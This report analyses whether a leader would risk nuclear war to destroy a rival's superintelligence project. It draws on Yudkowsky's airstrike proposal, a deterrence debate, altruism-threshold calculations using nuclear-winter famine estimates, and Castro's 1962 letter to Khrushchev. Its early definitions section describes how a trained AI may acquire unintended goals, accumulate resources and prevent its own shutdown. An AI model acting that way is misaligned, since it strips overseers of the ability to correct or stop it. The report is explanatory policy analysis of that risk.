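# Would a national leader sacrifice their own country to stop an AI catastrophe? Self-interest, deterrence and the race to superintelligence

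## The two decisions: destroying a rival's AI and halting one's own

Some AI researchers expect that an AI far more capable than people would escape human control and kill most or all of humanity. If they are right, a country that builds such a system endangers its rivals as much as itself, and the rivals have a reason to stop it. The United States and China lead AI development and both have nuclear weapons, so if one used force to stop the other, the result could be nuclear war. Would a national leader accept such a war, and the loss of their own country, to save the rest of humanity? The answer depends partly on how nuclear deterrence works and partly on how much weight leaders give to different people's lives.

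Suppose country B is a few months away from finishing a superintelligence. The leader of country A has read the intelligence reports and thinks the system may kill everyone on Earth. B's government disagrees, or thinks the risk is worth taking. A's air force could destroy B's data centres, which house the computers that train and run the AI. But B has announced that it will answer any attack on them with nuclear weapons, and A would fire back. The war would probably destroy both countries. Suppose also that much of the rest of humanity would survive. If the war ruined harvests worldwide, it would kill many of the people the attack was meant to save, and the case for attacking would be weaker. When asked what A's leader would do, most people say the leader would hold off and hope.

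### The terms of the scenario

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Many papers on AI races use the term AGI but go on to discuss superintelligence, because AGI could quickly lead to it. AI that does AI research would help build its successor, which would do the research better still. Researchers call a fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion. This speed is why A's leader in the scenario has months to decide and cannot wait to see how things turn out.

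Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and nobody can correct it or switch it off. This can happen without malice. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, so developers may not learn which goal they have instilled until the system is in use. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a very capable system has a reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown. In this report, an AI catastrophe is a loss of control that kills or permanently disempowers most of humanity.

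Two well-informed governments could differ widely on p, the probability that deploying a particular AI ends in catastrophe, because the evidence is inconclusive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI of some kind would emerge by 2043, which is a weaker claim than even odds of catastrophe. They also cite a review of the evidence from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

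Mutual destruction is a nuclear war that destroys both superpowers as functioning societies. Each side can cause it because each has a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy has attacked. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, so enough of them should survive to fire back. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could locate them, or could run a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon for the opposing view, who argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes. The dispute matters to A's leader even if the AI stays perfectly obedient, because if Fearon is wrong, B may soon be able to attack A without fear of retaliation. A's leader would then have a second motive for striking early, unrelated to saving humanity.

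A threat is credible if the other side expects its maker to carry it out. B's threat to retaliate is fairly credible, because B would act on it only after A's bombs had fallen. A's threat to bomb the data centres is harder to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy A. One recent proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states threaten sabotage instead.

### Two decisions, three interests

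A's leader has to decide whether to attack, or at least whether to threaten to. A threat that works does A very little harm, so a leader might sensibly make one while hoping never to act on it, and might decide not to attack if the threat failed.

The other decision, whether to stop while a rival is close behind, belongs to whoever is building the AI. In B that may be the government or the head of a company. A very likely has laboratories of its own working on the same thing, so its leader may face this decision too. Halting a laboratory kills nobody, but the developer gives up its lead, along with whatever money, power or security the lead would have brought. A developer who halts alone may give these up for nothing, because the rival can still build the same dangerous system a little later. Much depends on whether each side would race whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma) or would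 stop if it could count on the other to stop (a stag hunt).

Self-interest discourages a leader from attacking a rival's AI and encourages them to keep racing to build their own. Most of the harm from an attack falls on the attacker's own people, while most of those it saves are foreigners. Racing brings the winner large gains and spreads the danger over everyone alive. In both cases the people who decide bear only part of the harm that a bad choice would do, so what looks best to them can be a poor choice for the world.

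"Self-interest" can refer to the interests of the leader, the nation or humanity as a whole. A leader's personal interests include staying alive, keeping office and protecting a family. The nation's interests include the lives of its citizens and the survival of its institutions. Arguments about what "a rational leader" would do often switch between these interests, even though they can favour different decisions. For example, a president with a deep bunker might survive a war that killed most of the nation, but might not survive the AI. The president's personal interest would then favour war more than the nation's interest does.

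Some invented numbers show when the nation's interests differ from humanity's. Suppose p is 30%, an attack would certainly destroy B's AI, and nine attacks in ten would end in mutual destruction. A's citizens then face a 30% chance of catastrophe if their leader waits and a 90% chance if their leader attacks. People in countries that the war would spare face the same 30% risk if the leader waits, and an attack removes that risk. A leader who serves only the nation waits, while one who weighs all lives equally may well attack. If p is 95%, waiting is more dangerous than attacking for A's citizens too, so attacking requires no altruism. The leader in the scenario faces a real sacrifice only when p is high enough to justify war for humanity's sake but too low to justify it for the nation's.

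### Where the question came from

The question reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He has worked on making advanced AI safe since 2001, and his author page at TIME describes him as widely regarded as a founder of the field. In a TIME article published on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was the death of everyone on Earth.

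He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap as algorithms grew more efficient. He drew attention mainly for writing that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

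Many readers took this as a call to threaten nuclear attack, and VICE reported it that way in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. On 31 March Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed this. He meant a conventional airstrike, and the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country that owned the data centre. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, but he did mean that the allies should strike even if that country had nuclear weapons and had threatened to retaliate.

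Yudkowsky's illustration closely resembles the scenario of A and B. In it, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs might kill everyone, including their own populations, and Russia starts to build a large GPU cluster. Yudkowsky argued that the three allies would not think it in their own interests to let Russia proceed, even if they were certain that Russia would answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons. He also argued that they should say so well in advance, because the worst case would be for Russia to expect them to back down when they had already decided to strike. He blamed both world wars on that kind of unclarity. The allied leaders attack because they expect their own citizens to die otherwise, so they sacrifice nothing for strangers. The argument requires a very high p and almost no altruism, and it gives little guidance about a leader who puts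 p at 20%.

He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). States will evidently bomb data centres in wartime, but neither Iraq nor the United Arab Emirates had nuclear weapons, so these cases don't show whether a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival.

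Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan. A later version of the idea, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares. It relies on verification and on the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties.

The main objection to the 2023 proposal is that it amounts to brinkmanship, in which one side raises the danger of a war that neither wants in the hope that the other gives way first. Critics asked readers to imagine Beijing ordering Washington to close its AI laboratories or see them bombed. Washington would probably suspect a bluff and worry that giving in once would invite further ultimatums. So it would refuse, and it might move its data centres somewhere safer and speed up its research. When the deadline passed, Beijing would have to back down with nothing gained or start a war. Critics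 added that a world frightened enough to sign such a treaty would have gentler tools, such as sanctions, control of the chip supply and far more money for safety research. If the research succeeded, p would fall, which would weaken the case for risking nuclear war. A false report of a hidden cluster could also start the war by itself. Others objected on moral grounds. One commenter on a repost of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, considered the call for pre-emptive strikes on nuclear powers an example of the "naive utilitarianism" that people worried about AI risk ought to reject.

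Defenders answered that enforcing a treaty differs from blackmail because the allies would demand only the removal of one kind of facility, and would try diplomacy and sanctions long before bombing. This is a fair reply if the offender has signed the treaty or is weak. It is much less convincing for a nuclear power that never signed, which would see the treaty as an ultimatum from other countries. Otherwise, the two sides mostly disagree about p. Someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky would accept a war for almost any chance of stopping the AI, while someone who puts the danger from any single data centre at one or two percent will find the policy reckless.

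Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI to prevent extinction. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The authors also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They can more easily imagine either country risking nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to keep the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They find this especially plausible if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself. If they are right, national self-interest could lead a government to attack even though concern for humanity would not.

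### Who is racing in late 2026

The race is easiest to see among American companies. Zvi's *AI #195* (2026), a weekly survey of AI news, reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had drawn level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another. It is less clear whether the United States and China are racing each other. President Trump said in July that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", as quoted in Greminger's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, though they think American talk of a race could push it to try. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And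 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that this is its name for AI in general, so the title doesn't show that either government has superintelligence in mind. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

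## How much altruism the sacrifice would require

In December 2023, two people debated online whether a government would go to nuclear war to stop a rival's AI. One, the defender, wanted an international ban on building superintelligence and thought a superpower would fight to enforce it. The other, the sceptic, thought no country would. Their disagreement was partly about what leaders value, and simple arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on those values.

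### Would a superpower fight to enforce a ban?

The defender drew up a table of what two superpowers, A and B, might do. It gives his guesses, as percentages, of each one's chance of winning, which means ending up as the dominant power.

| A | B | A wins | B wins | Is it stable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceeds steadily | Proceeds steadily | 50% | 50% | No, A speeds up |
| Speeds up | Proceeds steadily | 99% | 0% | No, B speeds up |
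| Speeds up | Speeds up more | 0% | 98% | No, they keep overtaking each other |
| Rushes flat out | Rushes flat out | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| Bans AI, won't fight over it | Proceeds steadily | 0% | 100% | No, A speeds up or decides to fight |
| Bans AI, won't fight over it | Rushes | 0% | 1% | No, A rushes or decides to fight |
| Bans AI, will fight over it | Rushes | 0% | 0% | No, B joins the ban |
| Bans AI, will fight over it | Joins the ban | 50% | 50% | Yes |

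Going faster reduces safety. A country wins the race by going slightly faster than its rival, so neither holds back, and they rush so much that both lose 98% of the time. The other stable outcome is a ban that country A would go to war to enforce. Defying the ban would ruin both countries, so country B joins it, and the balance of power stays roughly the same.

The sceptic thought the table too pessimistic about racing and too optimistic about bans. If an AI that escapes control is only slightly more capable than one that people can control, then two countries racing as fast as they can might still have about an even chance each. An enforced ban would also become less stable with each additional country bound by it, because each would gain by pushing at the limits. This happened to the naval treaties between the world wars. The United States built better ships within the weight limits, Britain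 used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weights, and Japan withdrew.

The sceptic's main objection was that A would never carry out its threat. If A launches nuclear weapons, its people die within hours. If A backs down and B's AI proves weak, life in A goes on. If the AI is powerful and obedient, A's people live, perhaps under occupation. If it escapes control, they may still survive, or at least die later than they would have in a war. Backing down looks better in all three cases, so each government will expect the other to do it. Threats then deter nobody, and every country does best to build AI as fast as it can while preparing for nuclear war.

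The defender replied that this reasoning would wrongly imply that nuclear weapons deter no invasions and that nuclear war could never happen. A country facing invasion also has to choose between dying at once in a nuclear war and living under occupation, with some hope of driving the invader out later. If leaders always chose to live, he added, the countries enforcing the ban could invade B and dig out its data centres, or destroy only the data centres with nuclear weapons, because B's leaders would also prefer losing their AI to dying.

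He also argued that a government that had banned AI at home must be almost sure of catastrophe, so it would be willing to fight, and its rivals would see this in advance. The sceptic, he said, had imagined a government that expected B's AI to be weak or obedient, but such a government would not have banned AI.

The sceptic lists the outcomes of backing down without saying how likely they are. If p, the probability of catastrophe, is 95%, then backing down mostly gives A's people some extra months or years, which is worth having but much less than the list suggests. The defender is also right that the reasoning applies to B. Once A has bombed the data centres, B's leaders can retaliate and die or accept the loss and live. If leaders always choose to live, A can attack safely. So the same assumption supports both racing and attacking, depending on which side has to choose last.

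The defender's replies have problems too. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so the conclusion that no leader would deliberately start one isn't obviously absurd. A war could still begin through a false alarm or a crisis that got out of hand. A government can also ban AI at home without being willing to fight a nuclear war over it, because giving up a research programme does a country far less harm than such a war. A p of 20% might justify the ban without coming close to justifying the war. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969, and no war followed when the Soviet Union kept a large secret programme in breach of the 1972 convention against them.

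His table also makes the threat less credible than he supposed. If B is already rushing, A has a 1% chance of winning by rushing too and no chance if it goes to war. By these numbers A should race, and B can work that out. The ban holds only if, before B decides, A has somehow bound itself to fight. The table also gives A the same 0% when B wins the race as when a war destroys both countries. The sceptic's objection rested on the difference between those outcomes, since most of A's citizens would probably survive B's victory.

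Neither of them said much about the rest of the world. The defender noted in passing that a full nuclear war probably wouldn't cause human extinction. In a similar discussion, another participant asked whether leaders might destroy their own nations so that other countries could live. If war is certain to destroy country A, and A's leader would rather see it dominated than destroyed, altruism is the only motive left for attacking.

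### A condition for striking

The condition below is this report's own illustration and counts only lives. Let n be the population of the leader's country, c the population of the rival and r the number of people everywhere else. The altruism weight, a, is the value the leader puts on a foreigner's life relative to a compatriot's, from 0 for indifference to 1 for impartiality. The share of people in other countries whom the war would kill, mostly through famine, is h.

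Suppose a strike would certainly stop the AI and would certainly start a war that killed everyone in both countries. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth. If the leader waits, the expected loss is p times the value of all those lives. If the leader strikes, the loss is certain, and it consists of the leader's own country, the rival and some of the people elsewhere. The leader strikes only if

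p[n + a(c + r)] > n + ac + ahr

The United States has about 0.34 billion people, China 1.41 billion and the rest of the world 6.45 billion. Suppose h = 0, so that nobody outside the two countries dies. For an American leader with a = 0, the condition reduces to pn > n, which is never true; at p = 1 the leader is indifferent. This is the sceptic's conclusion, and it follows from assuming that the leader gives foreigners' lives no weight and that war is certain.

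If a is 0.1, ten foreigners count as much as one American. The loss from war is then 0.34 for the Americans plus 0.141 for the Chinese, or 0.481 in total. The loss from a catastrophe is 0.34 for the Americans plus 0.786 for everyone else, or 1.126 in total. The leader should strike if p is higher than the first total divided by the second, which is about 43%. For an impartial leader, with a = 1, the threshold is about 21%, which is the two countries' share of the world's population. If a is only 0.01, the threshold is about 85%.

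A Chinese leader with a = 0.1 needs a p of about 69%, because China has four times as many people to lose as the United States. A British leader with the same altruism weight, facing China, would need only about 24%. The size of a leader's own country doesn't matter if the leader is impartial, so the threshold for war between the United States and China is then 21% for either leader.

A fairly small amount of altruism therefore makes a large difference. Raising a from 0 to 0.1 lowers the American threshold by 57 percentage points, while raising it from 0.1 to full impartiality lowers the threshold by only another 22. We would need historical evidence to judge whether any real leader has come close to 0.1. The calculation so far assumes that the war spares everyone outside the two countries, which may be badly wrong.

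### How many people elsewhere would die

Nuclear weapons start fires, and if the fires are intense enough, they carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. The resulting cooling, called nuclear winter, makes harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war. The best-known estimate of the famine comes from a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues. The review *Extinction of the human species* reports their estimates that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. In August 2026, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* still relied on the study's range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food two years after a war.

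Xia and colleagues fed amounts of soot from 5 to 150 million tonnes into models of the climate, crops and fisheries. They assumed that countries had eaten their stored food and stopped trading food, and worked out how many people each country could keep alive. In the worst case, 4,400 weapons killed 360 million people directly. By the end of the second year, 5.1 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model had no food, even though people were eating half of the grain normally fed to livestock and wasting nothing at home.

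These totals include Americans and Chinese, but h excludes them. The two countries had about 1.65 billion of the 6.7 billion people. Even if all of them were among the 5.1 billion who would starve, about 3.4 billion of the roughly 5 billion people elsewhere would also starve, so h would be at least two-thirds.

A war between the United States and China would probably be smaller. *Extinction of the human species* gives a world total of about 12,500 warheads, of which the United States and Russia hold more than 11,000. A closer match may be Xia and colleagues' case with 500 weapons, 47 million tonnes of soot and 2.5 billion people without food. That gives an h between about one-sixth and one-half, depending on how many of the starving are American or Chinese. The comparison is rough because this case was a war between India and Pakistan, and different cities would produce different amounts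 of soot.

Scientists disagree about whether that much soot would reach the stratosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the dispute to the 1980s and finds that university scientists and civilian agencies have tended to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have tended to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists' judgement, but accepts that some of their criticisms are fair.

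Whether a nuclear war would cause nuclear winter depends heavily on how well modern cities burn. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a review written for a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war, finds estimates ranging from impossible to guaranteed. Many of the papers use the same climate simulations, so there is less independent evidence than their number suggests. Outside researchers can't easily check the sceptical results from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, because its data and code are hard to obtain.

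Congress asked a committee of American scientists to review the whole field. Their report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), concluded that researchers lack the data and models to link a particular war to precise social consequences. The committee also found that uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosions to the famine. The report offers scenarios for future modelling, including exchanges of 400 and 2,000 warheads, but contains no modelling of its own. The committee thought that countries would more likely use about half their arsenals, rather than all of them as some earlier studies had assumed. The United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

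Even if the soot rises, the number of deaths depends on what the survivors do. In the simulations in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2025), world production of food calories in the worst year falls by 23% with 16 million tonnes of soot, 53% with 47 million and 85% with 150 million. Changing which crops farmers grow where could double production in the worst case, but famine would still be widespread. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* estimates that maize production would take 7 to 12 years to recover, and warns that farmers might not get enough of the right seed.

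Other foods could fill more of the gap. Rivers and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade*, modelled the 150-million-tonne case and found that there would be a global famine if countries neither traded nor adapted. Many countries could avoid the worst of the famine by quickly expanding production of foods that need less sunlight or warmth, such as seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from microbes fed on methane. Continued trade would help further. Based on this work, Jehn thinks that cooperation and food aid could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths.

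Countries might not cooperate on this scale just after a nuclear war. Jehn points out that a much smaller shock, the rice crisis of 2007–2008, led to similar trade bans. A network model in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* suggests that a sudden loss of sunlight would disrupt the food trade more than a global loss of infrastructure would. Even if the world produced enough food, poor countries might go hungry without aid, and this war would have destroyed the two largest economies, which might otherwise have supplied some of that aid.

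A leader could therefore defend almost any value of h from near zero to about 0.7. For a war between the United States and China, 0.2 to 0.5 seems a reasonable working range, though one good study of how cities burn could change that range substantially. The table shows the value of p above which each leader would strike.

| Leader | Altruism weight | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
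| American | 0.01 | 85% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Chinese | 0.01 | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| American | 0.1 | 43% | 54% | 71% | 83% |
| Chinese | 0.1 | 69% | 75% | 85% | 91% |
| Either | 1 | 21% | 37% | 61% | 76% |

Famine matters most to the most altruistic leaders, because saving foreigners is their reason for striking. At h = 0.5 the impartial leader's threshold almost triples, to 61%, and the threshold for the American leader with a = 0.1 is only ten points higher. A leader who cares more about allies than about other foreigners would have another reason to hesitate. In the simulations by Xia and colleagues, food production falls most in the northern mid and high latitudes, where most of America's allies are, and least in places like Australia.

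### Changing the assumptions

The condition assumes that a strike is certain to lead to mutual destruction. In practice, A's leader would have to guess how B would respond. Let w be the probability that a strike leads to mutual destruction, and suppose that otherwise the strike does A no harm. This multiplies every threshold by w. A purely self-interested leader, who would never strike under the original assumptions, would now strike whenever p is greater than w.

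Much therefore depends on what A would have to attack. The sceptic expected a superpower to bury its important computers and surround them with air defences, so that only nuclear weapons could reach them, which would make w very high. Another participant replied that most data centres were still above ground and not built to survive an attack. Limited sabotage might carry a lower w than bombing. Nuclear weapons could also harm the attacker without any retaliation. Ross describes the astronomer Carl Sagan's argument from the 1980s that soot from a large first strike could cause a famine in the attacking country.

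A strike can also fail. Suppose it has a 30% chance of starting the war and, if there is no war, a 50% chance of stopping the AI. A self-interested leader's threshold then rises from 30% to about 46%, because A's citizens still face the original danger if B neither retaliates nor loses its AI. Even a strike that stops B might not end the danger, because a third country could build a similar AI later.

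The next table changes one assumption at a time for an American leader, starting from the original case of certain war and no deaths elsewhere.

| Change | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | never | 43% | 21% |
| The war kills half of everyone else | never | 71% | 61% |
| After the war, other countries still face half the original AI risk | never | 60% | 35% |
| A quarter of the people in both warring countries survive | 75% | 32% | 16% |
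| A strike leads to war only half the time | 50% | 21% | 11% |
| Domination by the rival is as bad as losing 30% of one's citizens | never | 37% | 20% |
| Future people count, and there are ten times as many of them as people alive today | never | 5% | 2% |

If the leader has some altruism, counting future generations lowers the threshold more than anything else in the table. The calculation treats 82 billion future people as foreigners and assumes that an AI catastrophe would prevent all of them from living, while the survivors of a nuclear war would eventually repopulate the world. *Extinction of the human species* partly supports the assumption about nuclear war, finding that such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. However, *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026), a bdnews24.com article from October, reports that the medical journal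 The Lancet warned that nuclear conflict could threaten humanity's survival this century. If the war had even a 5% chance of ending humanity's future, the 5% threshold for a = 0.1 would roughly double.

A leader might also care mainly about the future of their own nation, which the war would also end. If future people belong to nations in the same proportions as people do today, and the leader discounts future foreigners as much as present ones, every population in the condition grows by the same factor and the threshold returns to 43%. Future generations make a strike more attractive only to a leader who thinks humanity's future would be about as valuable without America in it, and few politicians are likely to think that.

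The fear of domination has almost no effect while war is certain. A self-interested leader would then have to believe that living under B was worse for the nation than dying. But once war is only a possibility, this fear can matter more than the fear of catastrophe. Let d be the harm of domination as a share of the harm of destruction, so that d = 0.3 means that domination is as bad as losing 30% of the population. Suppose that B will dominate A if its AI stays under control. Waiting then costs the nation p + (1 − p)d, and striking costs it w. The self-interested leader strikes if

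p > (w − d) / (1 − d)

With w = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the threshold is about 29%, compared with 50% if domination doesn't matter. If w falls to 0.25, below d, the leader strikes even at p = 0.

For leaders without altruism, then, the result depends mostly on the assumption that a strike means certain destruction. Neither famine abroad nor future humanity's interests affects their choice, but if w falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader who would never have struck does so once p reaches 50%, or 29% if they also fear domination. That fits Rendall and colleagues' view that a government would more readily risk nuclear war to deny a rival an advantage than to prevent extinction.

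## What leaders have been willing to sacrifice

The earlier arithmetic, which counts only lives, implies that an American leader with an altruism weight of 0.1 would attack at a much lower p than one who cares only about Americans. But real leaders also want to stay alive and in office, and some care more about a political cause or their country's honour than about either. A leader who accepts the country's ruin for one of these reasons may still talk about saving humanity, so such talk is weak evidence of altruism.

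The nearest historical parallel to the scenario of A and B comes from October 1962, when Fidel Castro urged the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons against the United States if American troops invaded Cuba. He expected Cuba to disappear in the war, and he gave the danger to humanity as a reason for the strike.

### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

In April 1961 about 1,300 Cuban exiles, armed and backed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs and lost to Castro's forces within days. Havana and Moscow both expected the Americans to try again with their own troops. In May 1962 Soviet envoys offered to station nuclear missiles on the island, and Castro agreed. American spy planes photographed the launch sites in October. President Kennedy announced the discovery on the 22nd and ordered a naval blockade.

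Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) that the air force had planned 1,080 sorties against the missile sites for the first day of an attack, and that an invasion would almost surely have followed. There were already 162 nuclear warheads in Cuba, though the CIA believed that none had arrived. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have fired at a landing force.

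At two in the morning on 27 October, Castro went to see the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, and stayed until seven. Blight and Lang (2018), two historians of the crisis, reproduce Alekseev's cable describing the night. Castro dictated and redictated a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes writing out drafts himself. He expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours and told Alekseev there was only a 5% chance that it would not come.

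In the letter, Castro distinguished an air strike on particular targets, which he thought more likely, from an invasion, and his request concerned only an invasion. If the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, he wrote, their policy would be so dangerous to humanity that the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. That would be the moment to remove the danger for good, however "harsh and terrible" the solution. Alekseev asked whether he meant that the Soviet Union should strike first. Castro answered that he did not want to say so directly, but that in some circumstances they should not wait for the first American blow. He said "we should wipe them off the face of the earth" if the Americans attacked Cuba.

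Castro almost certainly used the word "humanity" in the letter, although one English version, in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Castro and Khrushchev, 1962), leaves it out. Blight and Lang's text has "for humanity", and an English translation of the Russian copy, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), has "for all humanity".

Khrushchev was already negotiating with Kennedy when Castro's letter reached him. On 28 October he announced that he would withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The same day, in *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (1962), he advised Castro to show restraint and not to yield to his emotions. The letters the two men exchanged show that he answered the nuclear proposal two days later. He understood Castro's reasons but thought the proposal wrong, because it would have started a thermonuclear world war. The Soviet Union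 and its allies would have suffered greatly, and Cuba "would have burned in the fires of war". The Cubans would have fought bravely and "perished heroically". Communists fought imperialism, he wrote, "not in order to die" but to lose as little as possible and win more later.

Khrushchev was blunter in private. That day he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that the letter had left the Soviet leadership "completely aghast", according to the Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). He said a first strike could not disarm the Americans, because some of their missiles were underground or on submarines, so millions would die "in our country too". Only someone who had no idea what nuclear war meant, or who was blinded by revolutionary passion, could propose it, he said. In the notes he made before dictating his reply, *Notes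 of N.S. Khrushchev [on a Letter to Fidel Castro]* (1962), he compared Castro to a peasant in a poem he had learned at school. A bear attacks the peasant, a hired hand kills it with an axe, and the peasant scolds him for spoiling the skin.

Castro objected that Khrushchev had misread him. In *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, Alekseev (1962) reported Castro's explanation that he had not suggested striking first during the crisis, only if the Americans attacked Cuba and Soviet soldiers were dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev told him that the translation was accurate and that Moscow had understood the condition. Thirty years later Alekseev was less sure, and blamed his imperfect Spanish for some of Khrushchev's alarm. Khrushchev's memoirs, which Time excerpted in *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, have Castro proposing a pre-emptive strike to save the missiles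 from destruction. The letter's text supports Castro on this point. But a conventional invasion would have met his condition, so he was still asking the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons first, and against American territory.

At a conference in Havana in January 1992, McNamara asked Castro whether he would have recommended using the warheads, and what would then have happened to Cuba. Castro said he would have agreed to their use. He had assumed that any invasion would lead to nuclear war and that Cuba would disappear.

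### Was it altruism?

Blight and Lang argue that Castro was neither mad nor suicidal. He believed that an invasion was coming and would destroy Cuba whatever he did, so the only choice left was whether the United States would be destroyed too. They think that if Cubans had to die, he wanted them to die as martyrs in a just cause. This is plausible, though the language of martyrdom is mostly theirs. In the letter, Castro wrote that morale was high and that he still hoped for peace.

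If they are right about what he believed, the request was not much of a sacrifice, because a leader who expects the country to be destroyed anyway gives up nothing by asking for a strike. Any motive is then enough, whether altruism, loyalty to an ally or a wish for revenge. Yudkowsky's allied leaders are in the same position.

The strike would have killed most of the roughly 185 million people in the United States. Castro argued that an aggressor who struck first would gain a great advantage, so the people he hoped to protect were mainly Soviet citizens and their allies. Khrushchev pointed out that American retaliation would have killed many of them too. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many people in the rest of the world the strike would have saved. Castro seems to have used "humanity" to mean the people he regarded as victims of American power, which can hardly have included Americans.

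Castro's earlier decisions are better evidence of what he would give up, because he made them while Cuba still had a way out. Withdrawing the missiles might well have averted the invasion, but Castro preferred to run the risk. dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* quotes his letter of 31 October, in which he told Khrushchev that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, and that this had not led them to ask him to withdraw the missiles.

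His reasons had a lot to do with sovereignty and honour. In his speech to the Havana conference, *Castro Addresses Conference* (1992), he said he would have accepted the missiles' removal on "honorable" terms. On the day the deal became public, he had issued five demands, including an end to the economic blockade and the return of the American naval base at Guantánamo. He could not accept that two superpowers had settled the matter without asking him. He seems to have put honour ahead of his own safety as well. In mid-November he ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American planes. He then spent the morning at one of the anti-aircraft batteries, though the planes never came, because he felt a moral duty to be there if the Americans hit back.

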